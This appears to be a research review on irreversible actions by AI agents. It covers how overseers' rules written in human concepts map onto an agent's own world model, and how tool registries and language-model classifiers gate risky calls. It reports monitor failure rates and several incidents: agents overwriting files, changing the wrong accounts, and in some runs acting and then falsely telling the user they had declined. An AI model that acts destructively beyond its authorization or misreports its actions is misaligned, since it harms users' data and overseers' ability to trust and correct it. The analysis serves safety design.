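# Irreversibility rules written in human concepts and agents that plan in their own

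## The overseer's rule and the agent's world model

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps by calling tools to edit files, run commands, send messages or make payments. A common way to control such an agent is to let it act alone when someone can undo the result, and to make it stop and ask an overseer, which may be a person or a body, when nobody can. The overseer also writes a flagging criterion in advance. This is a fixed rule for which actions the agent must refer, written in ordinary words such as "deleting files" or "sending money". The agent, however, plans by predicting the results of its actions with whatever concepts it acquired in training, and these need not include anything that matches "deleting a file". The rule can stop a plan only after one set of terms is translated into the other.

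### Acting alone and stopping to ask

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a version of this arrangement to companies. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only watches. At the level called "agent operates, human approves", the agent works alone until something fails or it reaches a critical step, such as deleting a database or making a payment over a fixed limit. IMDA wants a human to approve at checkpoints that include irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a stricter design for an agent that defends computer networks. That agent may isolate an email or cut off a live session on its own, but it needs explicit human authorization to wipe data or destroy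 a credential.

Consumer products have worked this way since at least July 2025, when OpenAI released an agent inside ChatGPT that it had trained to ask before finalizing a purchase or sending an email. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, though OpenAI thinks flaws in the test made this figure too low. For financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions, it asked in 99.9% to 100% of cases. So an agent can learn to ask very reliably before the kinds of action someone has named. But these tests covered recognizable actions, such as ordinary payments, and the results have little bearing on whether an agent would ask before reaching the same outcome by a route nobody thought of.

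An overseer might care as much about the size of a harm as about whether it can be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for how far to automate an action, weighs five properties: the severity of a mistake, whether and how fast someone can undo it, how little time there is for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. It puts reversibility first because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) add in *Designing for Doubt* that a reader can throw away a chatbot's wrong answer, which changes nothing outside the conversation, whereas an agent's wrong action persists and, if it comes early in a long task, also limits which corrections remain available later.

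An action is irreversible for a given party when that party does not have the means to restore a particular earlier state, so a claim of irreversibility must specify both the state and the party. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five classes by how far someone can undo them, and it sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The acting party must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. Finally, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state, since restoring a backup does not make people forget a message they have read.

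Whether an edit counts as reversible depends on which state the overseer wants to be able to restore. Suppose an agent edits a shared document, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the agent puts back its saved copy, which restores the original text but deletes the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi ran this kind of case with test files. In both scenarios with a later writer, restoring the whole saved copy brought back the original and lost the later work. An overseer who cares about the original text would call the agent's edit reversible, but one who cares about everybody's work would say that undoing the edit caused the damage.

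### Why a fixed list

The overseer could instead let the agent judge what is irreversible. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours judgement over rules but also describes the advantages of rules. Askell and colleagues write that clear rules are transparent in advance, make violations easier to identify, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules cannot cover every situation, and following them rigidly can do harm. Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense where errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgement may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Irreversible actions are therefore a very strong candidate for rules.

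Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian reach a similar view from the engineering side. They want policy to define what counts as high impact and to tie that definition to specific tools, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and an attacker can manipulate it into treating a risky action as routine. Deciding what counts as high impact is also often a legal or business decision, which belongs with people who are accountable for it.

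Their experiment gives this some support. They ran seven models through 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and server administration, 120 of them hazardous because an input, a confirmation of the current state or an authorization was missing. With no policy on when to pause, the models stopped before the hazardous step in 50.8% to 80.0% of cases, depending on the model. With a check outside the model that ran before each tool call, they stopped in 87.5% to 90.8%. The scenarios are variations on only 24 originals, and one of the three parts of the outside check is itself a language model. The result therefore supports putting the check outside the agent more than it supports writing the check as a list.

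A list still has clear merits. An overseer can read it, argue about it with colleagues, and check afterwards whether the agent broke it. It is also meant to bind an agent whose judgement is poor, but this merit is more fragile than the others. If the agent's own concepts determine whether a plan counts as "deleting files", then applying the rule depends on the same judgement the list was meant to avoid relying on.

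### What the agent plans with

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. It may be explicit, as in a simulator whose programmers named every variable, or implicit in the unlabelled weights of a trained network. Its ontology is the set of objects, properties and events it uses to describe the world. One agent may use several levels of description. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that would think of an aeroplane in terms of wings when doing aerodynamics and atoms when doing chemistry. Many of the quantities in a world model are latent variables, which the agent or person infers from observations. The monthly storage bill can be observed directly, but whether the contracts from 2019 still exist in readable form has to be inferred from evidence such as a folder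 listing that shows their names.

In an invented case, a company tells an agent to cut its storage costs, under the rule "ask before deleting files or sending money". The overseer is the company's head of IT, and her ontology contains files, folders, backups and invoices. The agent's ontology, learned from long experience of running disks, contains blocks (the small fixed-size pieces in which a disk holds data), the price of keeping each block, and the chance that anyone will read it again. The agent plans to return the blocks least likely to be read to the common pool, where new data will overwrite them. It predicts that the bill will fall by a third and that almost no reads will fail.

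The agent doesn't represent anything in this plan as a file, or any event in it as a deletion. Some months later, the company's lawyers look for the 2019 contracts. The file names are still in the folder, but the files no longer open and there is no backup.

A little notation makes it possible to say where the rule went wrong. Let S be the set of states in the overseer's world model and S′ the set of states in the agent's. A state here is a whole course of events and not a snapshot, so that "someone deleted the contracts on Tuesday" can be a fact about it. The criterion F takes a state s in S and returns 1 if the agent must ask and 0 if it may go ahead. F cannot take a state s′ in S′ as its input, because F is about files and money and s′ contains blocks and prices. A translation c from S′ to S has to come first:

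F : S → {0, 1}  c : S′ → S  the agent asks when F(c(s′)) = 1

The rule applies to the plan only through F(c(s′)). Let s′ be the course of events in which the disks write over the rarely read blocks. A correct c maps s′ to a state in which the contracts are gone, so F returns 1 and the agent asks. If c instead relies on the folder listing, it maps s′ to a state in which every file is in place and the bill is lower, so F returns 0 and the agent proceeds, even though the rule and the plan are the same.

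In practice an agent assigns probabilities to many possible courses of events, so the overseer also needs a threshold. For instance, the rule could be that the agent must ask when the total probability of all the s′ with F(c(s′)) = 1 is above one per cent. The threshold deals with doubt about what will happen, but not doubt about whether c is right. The second kind of doubt is one reason for interest in pessimistic agents, which plan for the worst case among the models they find plausible.

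The search for c is older than today's agents. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described a form of the problem, which he called ontological crises, and proposed a method for mapping one world model onto another. Arbital covers the general problem under the name ontology identification. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center posed the closely related problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a trained model to report what it represents about the world.

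### An incomplete list and a failed translation

A missed flag is an irreversible action that the applied criterion lets through. The fault may be in F or in c, and the two are easy to confuse because the damage looks the same.

Suppose the storage agent has exactly the overseer's concepts, so c isn't needed. The agent could replace the company's photographs with heavily compressed copies under the same names. It has deleted no file, as the overseer understands the word, and sent no money, so F returns 0, but the photographs' fine detail is permanently lost. Or the agent could email the company's usage figures to a rival supplier to get a better price, and the email can't be unsent. IMDA's examples include sending communications and would have covered this, but the head of IT had not thought of it. In both cases, she can read and fully understand the plan, and see that her rule didn't cover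 it because her list was incomplete.

The plan with the blocks is different. If the overseer is told accurately what happened to the contracts, she will say the rule covered it, because by deleting a file she meant making its contents unrecoverable. F was sound for this case, and the error came from the translation. This suggests a rough test for any missed flag, which is to describe the true outcome to the overseer, fully and in her own terms, and ask whether the rule as she meant it applies. If it doesn't, the list needs work; otherwise the error is in c or in what the agent predicted.

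An overseer can repair an incomplete list by adding "compressing photographs" or "sending email", though she may never finish it. Adding entries does much less to fix a failed translation. If she added "making data unreadable" and "destroying contracts" to the rule, the plan with the blocks would still pass, because the faulty c sends it to a state in which all the data are readable and all the contracts exist. Every new entry in her words goes through the same c. She could write an entry about returning blocks to the pool, but only if she already knew that this agent plans in blocks and what follows when it returns them.

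Arbital isolates the difficulty with an imaginary agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is a good test because it seems easy to define precisely, as carbon atoms each bound to four others. Someone could know exactly what diamond is and still have no way to find it in the agent's model of its surroundings, a problem Arbital calls "unknown representation". Likewise, the head of IT knows what deleted files are but has no way to find them in the agent's model.

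Both faults can also produce false flags, where the applied criterion stops a reversible action. Under the rule as written, the agent has to ask before it deletes temporary files that any program will rebuild when it next starts. And if the agent moves old files to a cheaper archive, a c that relies on the folder listing will report them as deleted. False flags cause delay and can also weaken oversight. IMDA warns that people who approve requests are prone to alert fatigue, and an overseer who has approved two hundred harmless requests is likely to read the next one less carefully.

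Sources disagree about how wide the second gap is for present-day agents. Askell and colleagues expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because so much human text goes into its training. If they are right, c may be close to trivial for a notion as common as deleting a file, but they offer no measurement to support this expectation. Arbital, by contrast, argues that an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics, so mismatches can arise without such discoveries. An agent that had learned mainly from bills and disk traffic would seem more prone to these mismatches than one that had learned mainly from text.

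Real data losses do not fall into neat categories. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page records a product manager's July 2025 report about Google's command-line coding assistant. The assistant tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. It then moved the user's files one after another, overwriting all but one. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes an agent that was supposed to rename about 883 images. It wrote its renaming loop for the wrong command shell, so every image received the same new name and each one replaced the last.

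Neither account contains a deletion step. According to the users, both agents went wrong before translation, when they predicted what their commands would do. One assumed a folder existed when it did not, and the other expected hundreds of distinct names where the shell produced one. In both cases the predicted s′ was false and harmless, so even a perfect c and a complete F would have let the plan pass. A cruder rule might have done better. If the rule had required the agent to ask before any command that can overwrite a file, whatever the agent expected the command to do, both agents would have had to stop.

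## How written criteria are applied today: tool registries and language-model classifiers

A rule based only on the command can be applied without knowing what the agent expects the command to do. Developers today apply written criteria in roughly this way, using two methods. In the first, a person rates in advance how hard the effects of each of the agent's tools are to undo and records the ratings in a table, and a program looks up every call before it runs. In the second, a person writes the criterion in ordinary language, and developers use a separate language model to check each proposed action against it. Neither method uses c, the translation from the agent's world model to the overseer's.

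These checks sometimes fail, as do agents that work without them, and the right repair depends on the cause. One possible cause is an ontology mismatch, as with the storage agent that had no concept of a file. Another is a missing fact, as when an agent knows what a customer account is but can't see that two customers share a name. A third is poor judgement, as when an agent sees both accounts and changes one without asking. Only the ontology mismatch is a failure of translation, so it matters how much of the recent evidence is of that kind.

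### A table of tools

Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes scheme covers tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents. Waghmare and Sufi gave each of 536 tools on 20 servers a level from R0 to R4. The examples below come from Git, which keeps the history of a set of files, and SQLite, a small database.

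| Level | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act alone | Showing the changes staged for a commit |
| R1, restorable | The acting party can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify | Making a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
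| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time | Clearing the changes staged for a commit |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery: disclosure, or a loss that nobody can reverse or compensate | Never act alone | Running a query that changes a database |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration given earlier. An audit log alone does not meet all three, because it can record exactly what was there without giving anyone a way to restore it.

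A tool starts at the level of the broadest thing it can do. Rules about the arguments, the values the agent passes to the tool, can then lower the level for particular calls. Waghmare and Sufi want each lowering rule to match a narrow form that has been positively identified as harmless, and they reject rules that only check for the absence of dangerous words. A database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading, still might not be read-only, because the functions it uses and the server's behaviour also matter. A call that the table doesn't cover gets R4, unless the server is trusted and has supplied its own description of the tool. The enforcement program holds calls at R2 and above for human approval and leaves R0 and R1 to the user's existing permissions.

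In the notation used earlier, the registry replaces F(c(s′)) with a function G(a), where a is the tool call and its arguments. G doesn't use s′, the agent's predicted course of events, which helps when that prediction is wrong. An agent that believes its files will arrive safely in a new folder makes the same call as one that knows they won't, and G assigns both calls the same level. But G contains only what its developers knew about each tool when they wrote the table, and its levels describe calls that succeed as requested, so they don't cover tool malfunctions.

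### How far to trust the labels

Of the 536 tools, 333 are rated R0 and 115 are rated R4. These ratings are draft judgements. Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited them with AI assistance, and tested them in several ways.

Waghmare and Sufi compared the registry's labels with hints that MCP servers already attach to their tools. A developer can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or open-world, meaning that it reaches outside a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into levels: R0 for read-only tools, R4 for open-world tools, R3 for destructive closed-world tools, and R1 for non-destructive closed-world tools. They could compare 481 tools, and the hints and the registry gave different levels for 118 of them (24.5%). The hints gave a higher level in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether an agent would need approval. Of these, 41 needed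 it only under the hints and 20 only under the registry. Ten tools that the registry puts at R4 are marked read-only in the hints.

Thirteen of the 118 differences arise because the registry puts the tools at R2, "compensable", which no combination of hints can express. This is a small example of ontology mismatch, between two vocabularies that people designed for the same purpose. In the other 105 cases, both vocabularies could have expressed either answer, and the comparison can't show which was right.

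In a second test, Sufi reviewed 150 tools. He rated 148 and left two open for lack of evidence, and 75 of his ratings (50.7%) matched the registry. That figure doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because the only reviewer was a co-author, and for 139 of the tools he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI. Some of the proposals were wrong; one overlooked an option that let a search tool write its results to a file. The sample also included every tool at R1 and R2, which are rare in the registry, so even a flawless reviewer's match rate would not apply to the whole registry.

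The review does show where the criterion is unclear. Sufi's rating was higher than the registry's in 67 cases and lower in six, and the differences often depended on whether a possible outside observer counts or who is allowed to carry out the recovery. The disagreement was greatest at R1, the level at which an agent may change something without asking. Of the 31 tools at R1, he left one there and moved the other 30 up. In the terms used earlier, this is uncertainty about F, because two people who understand a tool equally well can still disagree about whether undoing its effect counts as restoration.

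In the most informative test, Waghmare and Sufi ran six Git and SQLite tools through 16 scenarios, with two sets of test data for each, and tried the undo. After an ordinary commit, the documented undo restored everything they measured. When the commit completed a merge, which combines two lines of work, the same undo restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to record that a merge is under way. When a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the end of the history and left the agent's in place.

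The database tools behaved similarly. Deleting a newly created table restored the database, unless the table used automatic numbering, in which case an empty internal table stayed behind. If someone had added a row to the new table before the agent deleted it, the row was lost, even though the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. The query tool, labeled R4, could be undone after all when the testers had saved the old values beforehand. No agent chose these actions, so the errors are in the labels alone. They come from missing information, since "committing is restorable" is true in some circumstances and a label attached to the tool's name doesn't record which circumstances apply.

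A call's effect can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had manipulated an agent, and identified 29 where they could tie the attacker's success to a particular action. A gate that required approval before every write would have caught 18. A gate that also became stricter about outside contact once the agent had read data would have caught all 29, while adding nine approval requests to the 1,895 in harmless runs. All 11 additional catches depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible disclosure, so they are better evidence that sequence can matter than of how often it does.

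### Searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to take the current state into account by looking for an undo path before each call. They too begin with a hand-written table, which they call an action ontology. It is an ontology in the sense used here, but it belongs to the human curator who writes it. The curator records how each tool changes named items such as a reservation or an order, gives each entry a confidence weight w between 0 and 1, and places it under one of five relations, which determine a score φ:

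- Another tool exactly reverses this one: φ = w.
- The tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds: φ = w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- Another tool compensates at a loss l, such as a cancellation fee: φ = w(1 − l).
- The tool uses up something that nobody can replace: φ = 0.
- The tool has an effect outside the system, such as an email: φ = 0.

A second layer, the state projection, lists the present values of those items. The program rebuilds it at every turn from the actual database and the calls already executed, so the agent's beliefs about the state play no part. When the agent proposes a change, the program works backwards through the proposed calls and looks for an undo step for each one. If it can assemble a complete sequence π, the score of the sequence is the score of its weakest step:

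φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over the steps u in π

The program refuses the call if no sequence exists or if the score is below 0.80. With w = 0.9, for example, a compensating step with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes, whereas a loss of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.72 and the program refuses the call. Adding one email to the plan brings the score to zero. In one set of logged airline decisions, 36.6% had an undo path that met the 0.80 threshold, but only 17.6% would have met a threshold of 0.85.

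The table depends heavily on human judgement. A customer who cancels a flight and books it again gets a new reservation number, so the curator classed rebooking as compensation and not as an exact reversal. Someone who cares only about being on the plane might have called it an exact reversal. The version that Kang and colleagues tested also doesn't simulate the state after the action or try out the undo sequence, so the sequence remains a hypothesis about how to recover.

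They tested it on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers, using six agent models in three domains. Average task reward, which reflects whether the agent completed the customer's task correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Gains were clearest in the airline domain, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, five of the six did worse.

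This kind of reward doesn't measure prevented harm. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may score better simply because something stops it from making changes, and one comparison suggests that this could explain much of the gain. Kang and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline table contains none, so this version refused nearly everything. It raised reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The two results are statistically indistinguishable, so they don't show that searching for an undo path helped more than refusing outright.

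Another difficulty is that the blocked calls include ordinary customer requests. Of 1,745 blocked calls, 910 had no undo path in the table and 833 had an outside effect. In retail, returns and exchanges of delivered goods were among the calls blocked most often. Nobody has labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the rate of false flags is unknown. But a customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants the effect that the table treats as irreversible, and an agent that stopped to confirm would serve that customer better than one that refused. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks for consent, but they don't consider their records of it reliable enough to compare.

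### Giving the words to a language model

Tables work best when each tool does one thing. A coding agent can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and no table can list all of them in advance. So Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked the user to approve every command or file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a language model decides whether to approve actions instead of the user.

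Some actions never reach this model. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files, pass immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, on the reasoning that the user can review them through version control. This assumes that the folder is under version control and that the earlier text was saved there, and a registry would have to declare this kind of assumption about recovery. An organization can also set rules that forbid certain actions or require a prompt, and according to Anthropic's configuration guide, these come before the model's decision. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to the model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

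The classifier receives the criterion as written instructions. It has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on things the agent has no basis to trust, or bypass review and affect other people's work. The rules therefore cover more than irreversible actions. The rule on irreversible loss includes examples such as mass deletion of cloud storage and "force-pushing", which overwrites a project's shared history. The classifier must judge a command by its real effect, not its wording. It checks the action against the block rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorized it. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

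It does this in two stages. A quick first pass gives only a yes or a no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 from staff use) | Real overeager actions let through (52) | Synthetic attempts to send data out let through (1,000) |
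|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second reading removes nearly all of the false flags and more than doubles the missed ones. The 17% matters most because it comes from actions an agent really attempted, but it represents only about nine of the 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed.

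When Anthropic examined the misses, it found that the classifier had usually recognized the dangerous command, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it, for instance because the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes). On this small sample, a language model seems to have little trouble connecting "irreversible loss" with a concrete command, at least for commands that programmers have written about at length. This gives some indirect support to the expectation in Claude's constitution that models trained on human text will reason in human concepts. The support is indirect because the classifier was interpreting the agent's commands rather than its own, and nobody examined the concepts the agent had used to plan them.

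Other errors occur because the classifier lacks information. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return. The explanations might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and including this material made performance worse in tests. As a result, if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that risky actions could get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or when there was too little context about the environment.

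Later changes address the second problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier is now given information about whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that might discard them, and whether the destination of an upload is public. Apollo Research, a safety organization, had tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. After the changes, which mainly supplied more such context, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from missing information.

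### Compared with a person

The same post describes an experiment on the alternative, human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester answered. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

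Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

Anthropic ran both comparisons itself, and it had a product to launch. The testers were working in an artificial project with nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful. In the second comparison, people chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The results apply to people who click through requests out of habit. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes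 changes to live systems.

Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% matters for any rule that relies on asking the user, because it measures the alert fatigue that IMDA warned about. Auto mode avoids some of this fatigue by asking less often. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

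### Agents that act before they know enough

Several 2026 studies test whether agents hold back without the check. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to carry out irreversible requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named passenger. In the hard cases, two reservations matched the name. The researchers kept the request fixed and varied what the search tool returned.

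When the tool listed both reservations, 36 somewhat older agents went ahead in 20% of runs. When it showed one reservation and a note that the total was two, they went ahead in 54%. Most of these agents could report the total correctly when asked separately, so they had the concept and the fact but used poor judgement. Adding an instruction to do only what the user's words authorized reduced the 54% to 9%, but it also made the agents more hesitant in clear cases.

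The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did much better. Whenever the tool returned a total of two, they opened the second reservation and never cancelled either one. But when the tool returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they went ahead with the cancellation in more than 90% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could have done better by being more discerning. If every lookup an agent may make returns the same results whether one record exists or two, then before it asks its first question, it must act equally often in both situations. Such an agent can't ask only when there is a problem, though it could ask every time.

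The researchers saw the consequences when they added a second customer with the same name and postcode to an existing retail test. The test's lookup tool returns the first match. When the other customer came first, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about one in five. A different lookup, which required a street address and returned an account only if the address matched, prevented these errors by design and kept the completion rate about the same as with a single customer.

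A rule requiring the agent to ask before cancelling an order would give less protection here than one might expect. The agent would ask, but the overseer would see what the agent saw, one customer with the right name, and would probably approve.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except for one detail, which made it wrong to go ahead with one of them. Agents could usually get the evidence they needed to tell which one they had. To pass a pair, an agent had to complete the sound task and decline or ask about the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026 and others have since replaced them, so the kinds of mistake are now more interesting than the exact scores.

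In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before noticing the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs where the right response was to hold back (115 runs), the agent acted anyway and then told the user that it had declined, so an overseer who relied on its report would have been misled. Some problems came to light only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these, a tool had returned the warning sign before the agent went ahead, which is again poor judgement. The models were also no more cautious when a task would change something (they held back correctly in 58.5% of cases) than when it only called for a report (61.8%).

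Missing information and poor judgement can occur together. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models work that was already correct, then falsely blamed that work for a later fault. The agent could find evidence supporting the work in its files, but it couldn't reach the system containing the fact that would have settled the matter. The sensible response was to leave the work alone and ask. Depending on the model, agents damaged the work in 12.5% to 60.06% of runs. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a website's security certificate setting after acknowledging that this would take the site off its encrypted connection, with no replacement available.

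The stronger models often did their damage after finding the evidence that should have stopped them, which suggests poor judgement more than ignorance. Mao and colleagues then added a gate that blocked deletions, rollbacks and similar calls until the agent cited checkable evidence or a user confirmed a second time. For the two models they tried it on, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.89% to 11.91%. Some of that damage could have been repaired later, so this isn't strictly a test of irreversible actions, but it is still good evidence for Askell and colleagues' claim that a fixed rule can protect against an agent whose judgement fails under pressure.

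### What each route leaves untranslated

Hardly any of these failures is an ontology mismatch between an agent and its overseer. But the experiments were poorly suited to finding such mismatches, so the results don't show that they are rare. The tools have names like "cancel order", the records describe customers and flights, and the testers set the tasks in English. An agent that works through such tools has to express its plan in human categories before it can act.

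The registry's curator translates words such as "irreversible" once into tool names and arguments, without using the agent's concepts. This translation doesn't cover effects the curator didn't anticipate. For example, the storage agent might carry out its plan through a tool that returns blocks to the common pool. If the tool isn't in the table, it gets R4 and the agent has to ask, which is the right result. If a curator has listed it as routine maintenance, because on most days the blocks hold only discarded temporary data, the call goes through and the contracts are lost. The default for unknown calls therefore protects much less against unexpected effects of familiar tools than against unfamiliar tools.

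Asking the head of IT for approval may not save the contracts either. The agent will describe the action in its own terms, as releasing blocks that programs seldom read, and she will have to translate that into human concepts without knowing what is in the blocks.

A language-model classifier can translate much more because it brings its own knowledge of what commands do. It might well recognize that new data will overwrite the released blocks. But it translates only the call and what the user has said, not the agent's prediction s′, and auto mode deliberately excludes the agent's explanations, for good reasons. Little information is lost when the command and its context are enough to reveal the outcome. With the blocks, however, the classifier may be unable to tell whether they contain the 2019 contracts, because that depends on a record of which block belongs to which file, and neither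 the call nor the user's messages contain that record.

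## How the translation fails

The record that the classifier lacks may exist inside the agent. An agent that can predict which blocks nobody will read must hold some information about them. If an overseer could apply her rule to that prediction, she wouldn't have to work out the outcome from a command, but she would need a correct c. Robot designers face much the same task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robotic manipulation, identifies translation as the core challenge in enforcing a restriction, because someone has to convert ordinary language into a form the planner can use.

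This translation can fail in at least five ways, which need different repairs.

| Failure | Cause | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| No counterpart | Nothing in the agent's model varies with the thing the rule is about | Missed flag |
| One human concept, several agent concepts | c recognizes some of the agent's versions and omits the rest | Missed flag |
| One agent concept, flagged and unflagged cases | The agent groups together cases that the rule separates | Missed or false flag, depending on how c labels the group |
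| Harmless steps, harmful plan | The check looks at each step, but the loss comes from the combination | Missed flag |
| Changed model | c stays the same while the agent's concepts change | Missed or false flag, often without warning |

### Missing, divided and merged concepts

The storage company's rule also covers sending money. Suppose the agent's model attaches a price to every block but contains nothing about accounts, payments or debts. The agent finds that prices fall if the company reserves three years of capacity, so it makes the reservation. The supplier charges the whole sum at once and gives no refunds. In the agent's model, the only change is that some prices have fallen, so c has no event to map to a payment. F therefore returns 0 and the agent doesn't ask.

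A better c can't fix this, because c is a function and gives one answer for each s′. If the supplier had cut its prices for free, the agent would have predicted the same s′, so c has to treat the free price cut and the three-year payment alike. The overseer can have c treat anything it can't match either as harmless, which leaves the payment unflagged, or as suspect, which makes the agent ask about every free price cut. The check can get both cases right only if the agent learns about payments or the check uses information from outside the agent's model, such as a table of tools.

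In other cases the agent's model contains the information but spreads it over several concepts. The head of IT thinks of deleting a file as one kind of event, while the agent's model may have several: returning the file's blocks to the pool, discarding the key to an encrypted archive, or letting the lease on a rented disk run out. If c was built from ordinary examples of deletion, it might connect only the first of these with the rule. If the agent then discards a key, c still classifies the archive as intact because every block is in place, although nobody can ever read it again.

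Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, gives two examples: different brain states can produce pain, and different combinations of genes can result in blue eyes. An agent that knew of only one gene for eye colour wouldn't realize it faced this problem. Someone who builds c can also miss the problem, because a list of the agent's ways of deleting a file doesn't show which ways are missing.

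Even a synonym can cause this kind of failure. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) presents a system that checks the plans of embodied agents against formal safety rules, using a vision model to describe the objects in a scene. A different vision model, or the same one with a different prompt, might use another word for an object, such as "metal", and a rule that uses the original word would no longer match.

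Dividing a concept into parts can also raise questions that nobody has had to answer before. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities answers that question, intentionally or not. Similarly, the agent might overwrite only the blocks that hold a contract's signature page. The overseer may never have considered whether that counts as deleting the file, and whoever writes c will have decided it for her.

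The opposite problem occurs when the agent has one concept where the rule needs two. The storage agent puts the 2019 contracts and the leftovers from old software updates in the same category, "rarely read". The difference has no effect on the bill or on the number of failed reads, so training gave the agent little reason to learn it. If c translates "release rarely read blocks" as "clear temporary data", the agent deletes the contracts without asking. If c translates it as "delete files", the agent has to ask about every batch of leftovers.

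A better c may help here if the agent's model contains more than the category. For example, c could also read which folder each block came from. Simply making the translation stricter has its own drawbacks, which can go beyond extra questions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that when a system turns several safety rules into rigid formulas, the formulas may contradict one another and leave the planner with no permitted plan.

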